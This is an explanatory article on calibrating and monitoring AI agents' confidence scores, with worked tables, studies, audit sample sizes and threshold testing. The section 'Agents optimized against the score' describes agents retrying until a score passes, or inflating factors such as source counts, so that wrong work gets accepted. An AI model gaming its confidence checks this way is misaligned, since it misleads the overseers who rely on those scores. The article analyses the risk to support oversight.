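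Isotonic regression, which dates from 1955, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower success rate. It sorts past cases by score and merges neighboring groups wherever the success rate falls. The table applies both methods to 100 past actions, 20 at each score:

| Raw score | Right, out of 20 | Success rate | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
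| 0.6 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.575 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.575 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The raw scores average 0.70, but only 61% of the actions were right. Platt scaling fits α = 4.19 and β = −2.45. Isotonic regression merges the actions scored 0.6 and 0.7 because the success rate was lower for those scored 0.7. Of these 40 actions, 23 were right. Isotonic regression follows the data more closely than Platt scaling does, including random variation, so it generally needs more cases.

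Recalibrating scores with an increasing function keeps their order, so it can't fix a poor ranking, however low the ECE becomes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model, on tasks in a command-line shell, and the model completed 22.5% of them. Each run's score was the average of the model's token probabilities, recalibrated with a one-factor logistic regression. The ECE was 0.006, which is almost perfect, but the AUROC was 0.482, no better than guessing. The Brier score was 0.175, slightly worse than the 0.174 that would have come from giving every run a score of 0.225.

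### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Better ranking requires more information. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (January 2026) introduced Salesforce's Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a regularized logistic regression with 48 factors. All of them come from the record of token probabilities a model produces during a run. They describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, their values at the first and last steps, and the number of steps and tokens in the run.

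The Salesforce team tested HTC on eight benchmarks, most with 500 runs each. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the runs and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every run had been tested once. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the lasso version had an ECE of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.752, while stated confidence had 0.121 and 0.655.

Recalibrating the average token probability of the last step gave an ECE of 0.071, almost as good as HTC's, but an AUROC of only 0.698. HTC's extra factors therefore helped mostly with ranking. In a separate test on SimpleQA with training sets of 100 to 400 runs, HTC had lower and steadier errors than five more complex models, including neural networks with thousands of parameters.

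HTC's lowest ECE came on Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of very hard questions:

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Last-step token probability, recalibrated | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HTC, lasso version | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| Constant 0.10 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |

The last row is a calculation that assumes a success rate of 10%, which the other results imply. Before recalibration, the token probability had an ECE of 0.686 and a Brier score of 0.561. If it was always about 0.686 too high, the p(1 − p) part of the Brier score is 0.561 − 0.686² ≈ 0.09, which fits a success rate p of 10%.

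When nine attempts in ten fail, a score can be well calibrated just by being low. Stated confidence averaged about 76%, about 66 percentage points too high, and any score that stays close to 0.10 removes this gap. HTC's Brier score was no better than a constant score's, and its AUROC was only slightly higher than that of stated confidence. At a threshold of 0.90, an agent using HTC's score would hardly ever act alone. That is right for an agent that usually fails, but an operator could get the same result without fitting 48 weights.

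The recalibrated token probability did much worse, probably because the team used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number. This can lower a score of 0.80 towards 0.50 but not below 0.50. Platt scaling has a second parameter, β, so it could have lowered the scores to about 0.10.

The Salesforce team also fitted HTC on one benchmark and applied it to another without further training. The table compares these transferred scores with scores fitted on the target benchmark itself:

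| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE, transferred | ECE, fitted on target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The weights transferred well between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, which both have factual questions, but badly to GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, they preserved the ranking but not the calibration. The team attributes this to different reasoning patterns, since MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test.

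A difference in success rates would be a simpler explanation. Weights fitted on Humanity's Last Exam had an ECE of 0.690 on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that the agent got most MMLU-Pro questions right. A model fitted on MMLU-Pro would therefore predict frequent success, but most attempts at Humanity's Last Exam fail. If this is the main cause, a modest number of labeled attempts should be enough to correct b without changing the ranking.

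Finally, the team fitted one set of weights on seven benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. The pooled weights had the lowest ECE (0.118, against 0.142 for weights fitted on GAIA itself), which the team calls a promising basis for a universal calibrator. But they did worse than the GAIA weights on the Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Always predicting the success rate gives a Brier score of at most 0.25, so the pooled weights added little at best. Labels from 165 GAIA runs were more useful than labels from about 3,400 runs on other benchmarks.

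### QueryProof: a fitted model that lost to a hand-weighted rule

In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) reports a failure in more detail than most builders do. QueryProof, Lee's analytics agent, answers business questions by writing database queries. It should not answer when a word such as "revenue" has two definitions or when the database lacks the necessary data. Fixed rules check each query and its result before the agent returns an answer.

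Lee first built a hand-weighted confidence score from the agent's record of these checks. The score could not rank the answers to the development questions, because they had all passed the same checks and most got the same score. Isotonic regression mapped all the scores to a single value. Lee then fitted a ridge logistic regression with four factors: the number of table joins in the query, the query's length, the number of repair attempts and the number of unresolved problems. The last factor got no weight because it never varied among the returned answers.

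On 80 test questions, the agent returned 37 answers, of which 24 were right. Lee scored these 37 with both methods:

| Score | ECE | Brier score | Error rate averaged over all levels of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 0.337 | 0.336 | 0.436 |
| Hand-weighted rule | 0.189 | 0.253 | 0.164 |
| Constant 0.65, calculated | 0 | 0.228 | 0.351 |

The fitted model did worse than the hand-weighted rule on every measure, and it ranked the answers worse than random order would. Its ECE was close to the 35% error rate, as it would be if the model scored nearly every answer close to 1. The hand-weighted rule ranked the answers well this time, but its Brier score was also worse than the constant's.

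All 13 wrong answers were to questions the agent should not have answered, of which 4 were ambiguous and 9 were unanswerable. Lee fitted the weights only on answers to answerable questions, so the training cases contained no mistakes of this kind. The factors would not have helped much either, because they describe the query, not the question. The fitted model gives higher scores to short queries with few joins, but an agent can write a short, simple query for a question that has no answer.

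The numbers are weak evidence. With 37 answers, each one accounts for almost 3 percentage points of the error rate. Lee also generated the 80 test questions from only ten families of templates, so many of the answers are variations on each other.

Lee also discloses that five phrases in the agent's hand-written synonym list matched all 16 ambiguous test questions and none of the development or validation questions, so they must have come from the test set. Lee removed them before the test, but knowledge of the test questions could still have influenced the design. That knowledge might have helped a hand-weighted rule more than a regression fitted on other questions.

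The comparison has another bias against the fitted model. When the fitted model's score was low, QueryProof withheld the answer or passed the question to a larger model, so the 37 answers are the ones left after this selection. Without the selection, the agent returned 41 answers, including two wrong numbers for answerable questions. With it, the agent made no such errors but declined four more questions that it should have answered. The fitted model may therefore have caught some of the errors it was trained on, although Lee's test can't separate its effect from the larger model's.

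None of this weakens the explanation for the failure. A regression can't learn to detect a type of mistake missing from its training cases unless its factors happen to respond to that type.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

Researchers have also looked for better factors inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on to the next layer. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) decoded each layer's activations into text and measured how similar this text was to the model's final tool call. They expected a call that takes shape gradually to be more reliable than one that changes in the last few layers. They combined these similarities with the token probability of the call using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

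Researchers tested three small Llama models on requests that required one of 50 software tools. In one version, a correct call earned 1 point, a wrong call lost 9, and making no call earned 0, so the agent should make a call only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. When the agent relied on the unadjusted token probability, it lost between 0.32 and 1.53 points per request. After the probability was recalibrated, all three models scored 0.00, apparently because almost no calls still passed the threshold.

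With the additional factors, the agents earned between 0.013 and 0.024 points. When the penalty for a wrong call was only 1 point, they earned 0.07 to 0.10, compared with at most 0.03 after simple recalibration. Both methods were about equally well calibrated, so the gain came from better distinguishing right calls from wrong ones.

Mammen and colleagues applied the idea to whole runs. They took the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the run, and compressed them to 64 numbers. A ridge logistic regression turned these into a score, which they recalibrated by Platt scaling. A second method summarized how much the activations changed between steps. They tested both methods on three open coding models, each on shell, database and Python tasks.

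In all nine combinations, one of the two new methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score. The method based on averaged activations had an AUROC between 0.650 and 0.842 and beat HTC in eight of the nine. But one of the new methods had the best ECE in only three combinations, while the recalibrated token probability had the best ECE in four, even though its AUROC never exceeded 0.702. An evaluator who compared only ECEs would often have picked the score with the worst AUROC.

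These methods require access to the model's activations, so most customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT can't use them. The tests also used small models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the shell benchmark had only 200 tasks.

### Separate curves for different parts of an action

A single recalibration curve can't correct errors that differ between types of action. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied a similar problem in robots. Their models take camera images and an instruction, such as putting a bottle on a rack, and choose commands for a simulated arm. Each command has seven parts, such as turning the wrist and opening the gripper, and the model assigns a probability to its choice for each part. The usual confidence score is the average of these seven probabilities.

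The ECE differed by up to a factor of two between the parts. Zollo and Zemel therefore fitted a Platt curve for each part and averaged the results:

score = (1/7) Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(α_d p_d + β_d))

Here p_d is the probability the model gave to its choice for part d. For each set of tasks, 100 simulated trials were used to fit the curves and 400 to test them. Separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than one curve for the average, sometimes by almost 20%.

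Separate curves also act as weights, so unlike a single rising curve, they can change the ranking. If a part barely predicts success, its α_d is small and its probability hardly affects the score. The final average is still not guaranteed to be a calibrated probability, since an average of calibrated forecasts is usually too cautious. The robots were simulated, and the models had been trained for these tasks.

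For a software agent, the equivalent would be one curve for refunds and another for address changes, with fewer cases to fit each.

### What decides whether fitting helps?

The number of labels needed depends on the number of weights to fit. Subramani and colleagues found that recalibrating the token probability alone was the best method with up to about 150 labeled calls, but it stopped improving after that. Their random forest did better with 300 calls than simple recalibration did with all 1,500.

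Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 cases per factor would require 720 to 960 runs for HTC's 48 factors. The Salesforce team had only 132 training runs at a time on GAIA. The ridge version, which keeps all 48 factors, had an AUROC of 0.620 there, while the lasso version, which kept about five, had 0.686. A designer with few labeled runs should recalibrate an existing score or fit only a handful of factors.

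More factors help only if they add different information. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) fitted combinations of up to 17 confidence signals for answers from four language models. The signals included token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers to the same question. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. Gains appeared with as few as 100 labels.

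However, when the combination included only six measures based on token probabilities, it beat the best of the six in just 11 of 20 settings. When it included only measures of agreement and other signals that don't need token probabilities, it beat the best of those in 19 of 20.

The same limit may apply to HTC, because all its factors come from token probabilities. On the combined runs from seven benchmarks, all 48 factors together had an AUROC of 0.843, but ten measures of stability within steps reached 0.828 by themselves. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks probably raise both figures. Even five factors describing run length reached 0.783, perhaps because length helps identify the benchmark.

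Above all, the training cases have to resemble the cases the agent will face, including the mistakes it will make. Chauhan and colleagues found that combinations fitted on one dataset lost at most 0.03 in AUROC on a related one, but they did not report the ECE after the transfer. That omission matters because a method can still rank cases well after a change of task that ruins its calibration, as HTC's result on Humanity's Last Exam shows. Subramani and colleagues left out one software tool at a time and found that their method did no better than simple recalibration on tools absent from the training data.

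The way a developer splits the data can hide such problems. If variations of the same question are in both the training and test sets, the fitted model can score well by recognizing the question type. Lee avoided this by holding out whole families of questions, and found that a random split would have made the results look roughly five times better.

A new agent can also differ from those in the training data. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested a model that predicts partway through a coding run whether the run will succeed. Cao used runs by ten agents on the same 500 tasks and applied the model to agents absent from its training data. Most agents had similar calibration error. But predictions of success for GPT-5-mini were typically about 14 percentage points too high, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus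 4.6 were about 11 points too high. Both errors persisted when Cao changed which other agents were in the training data, so an operator could find them only by checking the predictions against each new agent's own outcomes.

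## Why does a calibrated score stop being calibrated in use?

Recalibration makes a score match the success rates in the cases used to fit it. Once the agent is in use, both the cases and the agent can change, so the score may no longer match. The operator may not notice, because people review only some of the actions, and the score influences which ones they review and how they judge them.

### A change in the mix of cases

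In the worked example, 600 actions have a recalibrated score of 0.90, 300 have 0.70 and 100 have 0.50, and 800 of the 1,000 actions are right. Suppose the company launches a complicated product that triples the number of cases of the kind the agent fails on. The other 800 cases stay the same, and the hard cases receive high and low scores in the same proportions as before.

| Score | Right | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
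|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 540 | 60 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 210 | 90 | 270 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The AUROC is still 0.706, because a right action outscores a wrong one as often as before. But the ECE rises from 0 to 0.20, and an operator who lets through the actions scored 0.90 now has an error rate of 25% instead of 10%.

This kind of shift is easy to correct once noticed. Failures have tripled relative to successes, so the odds of success at every score are a third of what they were. At a score of 0.90, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. In a logistic regression, only the constant b has to change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labeled cases from the new setting restored most of the calibration. In the example, 50 cases would estimate the new overall success rate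 of 57% only to within about 14 percentage points either way, which is enough to correct a large shift but not a small one.

The correction also assumes that the new hard cases look like the old ones. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a change in the inputs by putting the text in capital letters, which lowered the model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A recalibration map fitted on the normal text brought the ECE back to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized text brought it to 0.116. For a fine-tuned version of the model, the map fitted on normal text achieved only 38% of the improvement of the one fitted on capitalized text.

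### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals offer a longer record of what happens to a score in use. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, sells a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score runs from 0 to 100 and updates every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version, a regularized logistic regression with fixed weights.

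*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found poor calibration and an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of the hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how the outcome was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already recognized. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. The 2021 result therefore reflects the change in how accuracy was measured more than the change in patients.

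The pandemic provided a clearer case of changing patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in each health system. With the threshold still at 6, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, but the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the increase may have been justified.

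The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is more flexible, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in four health systems that had trained it this way. It ranked patients better than the first version in all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

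Local training didn't turn the score into a probability either. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated a version trained on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. No more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold. The ECE of 0.05 is not small when only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, and a constant score of 0.029 would have had an ECE of 0. The team checked for drift week by week and found none, but it tracked only measures of ranking, which can stay the same while calibration deteriorates.

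Even on one set of patients, a model's measured performance depends on whether it is evaluated per hospitalization or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local training. The AUROC was 0.86 using the highest score from each hospitalization, but 0.62 using every prediction separately, as a nurse would experience them. The per-hospitalization figure is higher partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner, which gives the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Run length distorted Hathidara's results for agents in much the same way.

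### A new model or prompt

An update to the agent can make old outcomes misleading, as in AWS's 50-action window, and the change takes longer to show in a longer log. Suppose the log contains 2,000 actions scored 0.90, of which 1,800 were right. After an update, the agent takes 200 more actions with that score and gets 160 right. The combined success rate is 89%, so the score still looks accurate. The success rate for the new actions alone is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 85%.

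A confidence threshold chosen for one model doesn't reliably work for another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold across models. One model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, fell 28 points when the model used another model's threshold.

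A model update can raise average accuracy while the new version fails on questions that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks, and no single signal, including either version's confidence, reliably predicted which questions these would be. An agent's good record of handling refunds is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle them after an update, even if the update improved its overall accuracy.

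If a language model judges which actions were right, updating the judge changes the labels as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared how old and new versions of three judges rated the same material. In one pair, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.61, while each version agreed with its own earlier ratings at 0.68 or more. An operator who updates the agent and the judge together can't tell which one caused a change in the measured success rate.

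Calibration sometimes transfers to new agents. When Cao applied one predictor to pairs of agents it had not been trained on, the two agents' calibration gaps typically differed by only 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure.

### Errors that nobody reviews

Outcomes are often missing for the actions that matter most. If people review only the actions that score below the threshold, the operator learns almost nothing about the ones the agent takes alone.

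Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalizing it in machine learning: when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are visible, those outcomes may reveal little about how well a different decision rule would do. Doctors have long known a version of it as verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the standard example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that person. An agent usually produces the reverse pattern, because the automatically approved actions are the ones without a verdict on whether they were right.

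The operator can measure P(right | score, reviewed) but needs P(right | score). If the log contains every reason for choosing a case for review, a statistician can sometimes correct for the difference by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are rarely reviewed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains why this correction fails when the choice depended on something nobody recorded. For example, a reviewer might pick out refunds because the customer's message sounded odd.

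De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain every relevant factor. Giving some reviewed cases extra weight can't correct for a strict threshold, for example, because no cases above it are reviewed. Retraining on the accepted cases alone doesn't help either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* constructs an example in which every accepted case turns out well and a model retrained only on those cases can end up arbitrarily far from the right one. QueryProof's fitted model had a related gap because its training pool contained no unanswerable questions.

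The remedy is to review a random sample at every score level, including the highest. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and acts alone at 0.90 or above. Reviewers check all 2,000 actions below the threshold, plus 200 randomly chosen actions from each of two bands above it. The example assumes for now that they recognize every error.

| Average score | Actions | Reviewed | Errors found | Errors estimated | Errors the score implies |
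|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 5,000 | 200 | 12 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.92 | 3,000 | 200 | 30 | 450 | 240 |
| 0.80 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The score is perfectly calibrated below the threshold, but above it the random sample suggests that the agent made about 750 errors on its own, almost twice the 390 that the scores imply. In the top band, reviewers checked one action in 25, so each error they found counts as 25 in this estimate. Without the sample, an operator might assume that the score is also calibrated above the threshold.

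The estimates are rough. In the top band, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 3% to 10%, which barely excludes the 3% that the score implies. In the next band, it is 10% to 21%, clearly above the implied 8%. Pooling all 2,400 reviews without weights would give an error rate of 25%, while the weighted estimate for the whole month is 13%.

Audits in practice can be much smaller. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked a language model's answers about clinical trials. They confirmed 35 of the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. Finding no errors in 24 answers is still compatible with an error rate of up to 12% (the 95% upper bound), about the same as the 5 in 40 found among the least confident answers. *Confidence / Uncertainty Capture and Routing*, a governance template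 for financial firms, recommends sampling low-, medium- and high-confidence outputs every month or quarter and counting the confident ones that were wrong. It doesn't specify a sample size or require random sampling.

### Mistakes that become precedents

A missed error does more damage if the system stores the action as a good example. In the earlier example with Adjudon's weights, a stored mistake added 0.105 to the score of its next occurrence. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the mistake first scores 0.83, so a person reviews it. If the reviewer wrongly approves it, the next occurrence scores 0.935 and the agent acts without review. No reviewer sees that mistake again unless a random audit includes it. Even if reviewers catch the mistake 80% of the time, the chance that they approve it at least once in ten reviews is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

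Agents also copy the completed tasks they have stored, so *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compared rules for choosing which ones to store. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| Agent | Store nothing new | Store everything | Store what a model approves | Store what is actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
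| Network security | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Storing everything never worked better than storing nothing new, and it was clearly worse for two of the agents. Storing only what a language model approved helped the health records agent a great deal but made the driving agent worse. For the last column, each result was checked against the known answer, as a substitute for a strict human reviewer. In an automated system, a high confidence score takes the place of the approving model, so the gap between the last two columns is the better guide to what an operator can expect. A store that accepts only actions with verified outcomes avoids most of the problem, but it grows more slowly.

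### Reviewers who see the score

People who check an agent's work usually see its score, and an inflated score can affect their judgment. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 AI answers, half of them wrong, using only the displayed confidence. In the first ten trials, participants accepted 62% of the wrong answers when the AI was overconfident and 48% when its confidence scale was well centered.

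By the last ten trials, the figure for the overconfident AI had fallen to 19%, so people can learn to discount an inflated score. But participants found out after every answer whether the AI had been right. Someone reviewing refunds seldom gets feedback that quickly, and never gets it for errors nobody discovers.

Other experiments had mixed results on how much displayed confidence matters. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews several. In one, the confidence level barely affected trust. In another, it helped people decide when to trust the AI but didn't by itself improve the decisions they made with it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment drifts toward the AI's, so a reviewer's certainty is not independent evidence that the agent was right.

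The AI's suggestion can sway people even without a score. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI-labeled data. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public switched to a wrong AI recommendation at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

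This affects calibration because the reviewers' verdicts become the labels. In the audit above, 30 of the 200 actions in the band averaging 0.92 were wrong. If reviewers who see the score overlook half of these errors, they report 15, or 7.5%. That is close to the 8% error rate implied by the score, so the score would appear calibrated.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured a distortion of this kind with 410 annotators. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted many of them, and when the researchers graded the model against the resulting labels, its F1 score on some categories rose by as much as 56 points. The tasks were subjective, which leaves more room for influence than checking a refund amount.

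Outcomes that don't come from a reviewer can have the same weakness. In the four-system test of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates didn't change after the new version was introduced. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians during its test.

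Hiding the score is also the obvious precaution for a random audit. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, takes a milder precaution by showing reviewers a model's suggested label but making them select a label themselves instead of clicking "approve". This prevents the least careful kind of agreement, but reviewers still see the suggestion before they choose.

### Agents optimized against the score

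Designers may use the score as a target, for example by having the agent revise its work until the score passes the threshold. Suppose an agent can do 70 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 30. The score passes the threshold for 80% of right results and 20% of wrong ones, and the score's errors are independent between attempts.

With one attempt per task, 56 right results and 6 wrong ones pass, so 90% of the accepted work is right. If the agent may try up to five times, all 70 right results pass, and so do 20 wrong ones. The share of tasks accepted rises from 62% to 90%, but their accuracy falls to 78%, because the extra attempts give the agent more chances to get a lucky score without making it any better at the tasks.

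Training an agent to raise its score could harm calibration more if the agent controls some of the factors. The governance template for financial firms counts the distinct sources behind an answer, and an agent could add sources without making the answer more accurate. This is an inference, since no study seems to have tested it directly on composite confidence scores.

The closest evidence comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, which used ratings to decide which stored cases to delete. When a language model supplied the ratings, deleting poorly rated cases lowered the network security agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. When the ratings came from the known answers, the same procedure raised it from 63.3% to 67.7%. Selecting by a flawed score can therefore do harm, although deletion based on the model's ratings slightly helped the health records agent.

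### How soon can monitoring detect a change?

Some changes are visible without any labels. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the share above the threshold moves from 80% to 85%, the difference is about four times what chance usually produces, so a simple chart shows it within a day. The rise in sepsis alerts was a signal of this kind. An operator who sees such a signal knows that something has changed, but not whether accuracy has. The chart also won't show a change if an agent gets worse while its scores stay the same. That would probably happen with the search agent that stated a confidence of about 0.96 whether its sources were good or bad.

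Detecting a change in the error rate takes reviewed outcomes. A standard approximation gives the number of random audits needed to notice a rise from p₀ to p₁ with 80% probability, if the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm:

n = (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The table applies it to an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day on its own, of which reviewers audit 20.

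| Error rate doubles | Audits needed | Days | Extra errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 70 | 3.5 | 350 |
| From 5% to 10% | 150 | 7.5 | 375 |
| From 1% to 2% | 790 | 40 | 400 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 400 | 400 |

A very reliable agent's error rate can double more than a year before audits detect the change. The number of extra errors made in that time hardly depends on the starting rate, because rarer errors take proportionally longer to detect. Auditing a larger share of actions reduces that number, and reviewing 40 actions a day instead of 20 would halve it.

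Real audits will take longer to detect a rise in errors. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% looks like one from 5% to 10% and takes 150 audits to detect instead of 70. If refunds are one of ten equally common tasks and only refunds get worse, two of the 20 daily audits cover refunds, so the same rise takes 35 days to detect. An operator who repeats the test every week on new data should also expect two or three false alarms a year.

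The operator at least knows in advance when the model or prompt will change. Reviewing the new version's first 70 actions before they take effect would probably reveal a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20%. For an agent with a 1% error rate, detecting a doubling would mean holding back nearly 800 actions for review.

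## How can a threshold be tied to a known error rate?

An operator can find out how often an agent is wrong above a threshold by counting the errors among past actions whose outcomes are known, even if the score isn't calibrated. If 8 of the last 400 actions that scored 85 or more on an evidence index were wrong, the error rate at or above 85 was 2%, even though 85 is not a probability. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about deciding which of an agent's results need review: the score only has to put riskier cases lower. If the score ranks cases badly, the count is still correct, but the operator has to hold back more cases to reach a given error rate, or can't reach it at all.

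### Choose the threshold, freeze it, test it

The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the highest acceptable error rate, which depends on what errors and reviews cost, and a confidence level such as 95%.
2. Take a set of past cases with known outcomes and choose the lowest threshold that meets the target, preferably with some margin.
3. Freeze the threshold, along with the agent, its prompt and the scoring rule.
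4. Apply the threshold to fresh cases, count the errors among those above it, and calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate.
5. Let the agent act alone only if this bound is below the target. If it isn't, choose a new threshold and test it on another fresh set.

The lowest threshold that passes on one set of cases often passes by luck, so the second step is not enough. Bacellar measured how often this happens with the score for searches that need several documents. He split 1,000 questions in half at random 2,000 times, chose a threshold on one half and checked it on the other. The simple rule picks the lowest threshold whose observed error rate meets the target. The guaranteed rule, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017, also requires the upper bound on the error rate to meet the target, and uses a stricter confidence level to allow for trying several thresholds.

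| Target error rate | Simple rule: missed target | Simple rule: coverage | Guaranteed rule: missed target | Guaranteed rule: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 80% | 6% | 64% |
| 25% | 61% | 68% | 7% | 42% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| 15% | 67% | 35% | 4% | 1% |

The simple rule missed its target more than half the time. The guaranteed rule stayed within the 10% failure rate that Bacellar allowed, but at a target of 15% it found no acceptable threshold in 93% of the splits, so it held back every question in those splits. These targets are also far looser than most operators would accept for an agent that pays refunds.

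GitLab, a software company, advises firms to set an explicit success rate "over enough instances" before they give an agent more autonomy, but doesn't say how many instances are enough. The table shows how many cases scoring above the threshold a test needs for the 95% upper bound on the error rate to be at or below the limit.

| Errors in the test | To support "below 1%" | To support "below 0.1%" |
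|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |

In this test, reviewers can skip the cases below the threshold. At $5 per review, a test in which they find no errors costs about $1,500 for the 1% limit and $15,000 for the 0.1% limit.

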